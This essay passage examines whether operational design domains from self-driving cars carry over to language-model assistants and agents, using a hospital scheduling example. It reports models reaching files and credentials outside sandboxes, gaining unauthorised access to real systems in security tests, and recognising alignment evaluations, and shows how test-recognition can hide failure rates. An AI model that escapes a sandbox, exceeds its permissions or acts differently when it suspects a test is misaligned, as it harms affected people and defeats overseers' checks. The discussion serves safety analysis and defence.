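Some replies have a form that simple software can check. Line 1a of the hospital's ODD requires the assistant to give the leaflet's wording unchanged, so a program can compare the reply with the leaflet character by character. This check can't show whether the assistant chose the right passage, but it rules out invented advice. However, the patient doesn't get the plain-language explanation that a language model is good at giving.

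### Guards and micro-ODDs

That kind of check is typical of the approach Bloomfield and Rushby take in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that testing is never enough for systems that must fail less than once in a billion demands, and that engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They consider this infeasible for machine learning at present. They would therefore surround the model with simpler components that limit the effects of its mistakes, rather than try to prove that the model works correctly.

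Bloomfield and Rushby call these components guards. A guard may contain some machine learning, in which case a simpler guard monitors it, and the chain ends in conventional software that engineers can fully analyse. They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, where the aim is to justify confidence in the model itself through training, built-in guardrails and automated examination. They accept that most real systems will mix the two.

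The difficulty is that a guard needs information about the current situation. To keep a car away from cyclists, it must first detect them, and that takes learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby list ways to reduce reliance on such perception, including several different detectors, layers of defence and micro-ODDs, the narrow sets of conditions for which Koopman and colleagues set separate speed and distance limits.

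A hospital could use buttons to define micro-ODDs. If a patient presses "Cancel an appointment", the button identifies the subject, so no model has to interpret a sentence. Inside that micro-ODD, the assistant could use only the cancellation tool and a fixed confirmation message. Free text would fall under the strictest limits, and the assistant could respond only with wording from a leaflet or by referring the patient to a clerk. As in Koopman's patent application, the system would be allowed to do more only in conditions it had reliably recognised. The hospital would give up some convenience, and a patient could still press the wrong button.

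Run-time checks get weaker as the system becomes more general. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard can recognise an error only if someone has defined the safety requirements well, and an open-ended assistant has few that are precise enough. For general-purpose AI they rely more on *resilience*, the ability to recover after a failure. That is reasonable for a mistaken booking, which a clerk can correct. They don't consider resilience directly applicable where harm is irreversible, as it can be when a patient takes the wrong dose.

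A second language model may also be an unreliable check on the first, because the two may miss the same problems if they were trained on much the same text.

### Agents can leave the domain by acting

The shuttle leaves its ODD when the weather changes, but an agent can leave its ODD through its own actions. A monitor that checks only whether the current state of the world *c* is in the stated domain *S* can therefore approve an action that leads outside *S*. Before it lets a proposed action *a* run, the monitor has to establish that *f*(*c*, *a*) ∈ *S*, where *f*(*c*, *a*) is the state that would follow.

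Developers usually confine agents to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. Anthropic tests how its Claude models behave when the sandbox is deliberately weak. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of deliberately tempting cases, and that simple measures at deployment reduced this by up to 96%.

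Reaching outside the sandbox is a broader category than using what is there, so these figures needn't conflict. They also don't predict how often an agent will leave a well-built sandbox during ordinary work. But the fall from 39% to 3.1% shows that training can change this behaviour a great deal between versions, so a hospital can't carry an estimate over from one version to the next.

One real incident shows that the limits themselves can be wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI meant the model to act only within the simulation, but the model's permissions covered much more.

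In four other incidents, the stated domain was false. An outside company had built security tests in which it told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 records of model activity found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was found only in August because the first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A scan on that scale can show what happened, but it doesn't meet the requirement to detect an exit before it does harm.

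Limits on tools and permissions are much easier to check than limits on subject matter. If the hospital's agent may read the calendar but not delete from it, a short program can compare each proposed action with a list and block anything that isn't on it. The list is finite, the comparison is exact, and the program doesn't have to understand language. The check works whether the agent has made a mistake, followed a malicious instruction or pursued its task too eagerly, and it prevents the action, whereas a detector only reports it. AISI's remedy relied partly on such limits. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of them.

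Permissions can't replace judgement about what an action is for. The calendar agent needs permission to move appointments, and with that permission it can move the wrong patient's. But if the agent may move at most 20 appointments before a clerk checks them, an error affects at most 20 patients. Someone also has to try forbidden actions from inside the sandbox to check that the program blocks them, just as testers try to start the shuttle on a wet road.

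### Tests that a model may recognise

An ODD rests on the assumption that a system behaves in service as it did under the same conditions in testing. That assumption failed when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

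AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Considering the possibility doesn't prove that the model behaved any differently. If it did, however, the tests would describe the wrong conditions. Suppose that an agent oversteps its limits in 0.1% of tasks when it takes the task for a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it takes 96% of test tasks for tests, the measured rate is

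0.96 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.05 ≈ 0.3%.

If the model classifies only 10% of real tasks as tests, the rate in service is about 4.5%, fifteen times as high. Whether the model classifies a task as a test is therefore an attribute of the domain, but no instrument can measure it directly.

More tests like these help very little. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester would normally conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if only 40 of those runs showed no sign that the model was considering whether it was being tested, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate in such conditions is below about 7.5%. Even that assumes that the signs are reliable. Records from real use are better evidence, if someone reads them and the agent's permissions keep early mistakes small. Permission limits also block actions whatever the model believes about its situation.

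### When stopping does harm

For a text assistant, refusing to answer looks like the equivalent of a car pulling over. Refusing is safe when the person can wait or ask someone else, but less safe when the person will act anyway. A patient who wants to know where to park can phone the desk in the morning. A patient who gets no answer about a blood thinner the night before a procedure has to guess whether to take it, and either guess may be dangerous. The fallback needs to give that patient a way to get help, such as the number of an on-call nurse.

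Handing over to a person works only if that person has enough time and information. A clerk who receives only the last message of a conversation may not learn that the appointment is for the patient's son. False alarms also take up the clerks' time, so a detector that is too sensitive can leave nobody free for a patient who needs help.

Some companies pass blocked requests to another model. Pogorelec reports that when Anthropic's safeguards block a request to Claude Fable 5.2 about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. This resembles a vehicle's degraded mode. Switching to an older model makes sense when the concern is that the first model is too capable, since the user still gets some help. It would be a poor fallback for a medical question that the first model might get wrong, because an older model is unlikely to be more accurate.

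The monitor may stop an agent partway through a task. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of how agents go wrong, holds that an agent facing a request outside its scope should admit its limits, ask the user to clarify or even stop. This is good advice at the start of a task, but stopping halfway through can be the most harmful option. Suppose a doctor falls ill and the hospital's agent has to move 40 appointments. If a monitor stops the agent after it cancels the seventeenth patient's old appointment but before it books the new one, that patient has no appointment, and 16 others have new times that the doctor's calendar may not yet show.

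The developer can reduce this risk by planning for interruption:

- The agent books each new appointment before it cancels the old one.
- Software checks the permissions for the entire task before the first step, as a car should enter a tunnel only if it can get out again.
- The agent sends letters last, because nobody can take back a letter.
- The monitor stops the agent between patients, unless continuing would do immediate harm.
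- A log shows the clerk which appointments the agent has moved.

These measures work for managing a calendar because most of the steps are reversible. An agent that pays bills or gives orders to a laboratory can stop safely at fewer points, so its developer should require a person's approval before any irreversible step.

### How much of the method carries over

The case against starts with the shuttle's domain monitor, which is simpler than the system it watches because measuring rain doesn't require knowing how to drive. A monitor that judges whether a reply about blood thinners is within the assistant's competence needs much of the assistant's knowledge, and if a reliable one existed, the hospital could use it to answer the patient. Without such knowledge, software can check only the list of tools and permissions, and security engineers were restricting access to computers long before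 anyone wrote an ODD. On this view, little of the method carries over to language models, and using the term gives them a reputation for safety that comes from systems checked with rain gauges and test tracks. This could cause practical harm if a manager who sees a certificate with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ on it cuts the number of clerks.

The objection is strongest for open-ended assistants, which meet hardly any of the six conditions.

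Supporters of a partial transfer can reply that the objection compares language models with an idealised car. Real vehicles also depend on learned perception for some of their limits, and engineers respond by redefining those limits in terms of something they can measure. California's regulator did this when it barred Waymo from all freeways instead of only from closed lanes. The hospital does the same when it replaces a judgement about subject matter with a button, an exact quotation or a limit of 20 appointments. An access list covers only part of this, because it doesn't record which languages the hospital has tested, on which version of the model, or who takes over overnight. An ODD combines all these conditions and requires a response when any of them is not met.

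For the hospital assistant, the supporters have the better case. Simple software can at least partly check most of the lines in its ODD, and a clerk can take over during the day. The check on subject matter is still weak, so the hospital should assume that some questions about medicines will get through. For agents, the answer depends on whether the developer can express the dangerous part of the job as actions. A developer can enforce "never send money" by withholding a permission, but "never send money to the wrong supplier" requires a check on every payment. The developer of an open-ended assistant can limit its tools in the same way, but has no run-time check for most of its answers.
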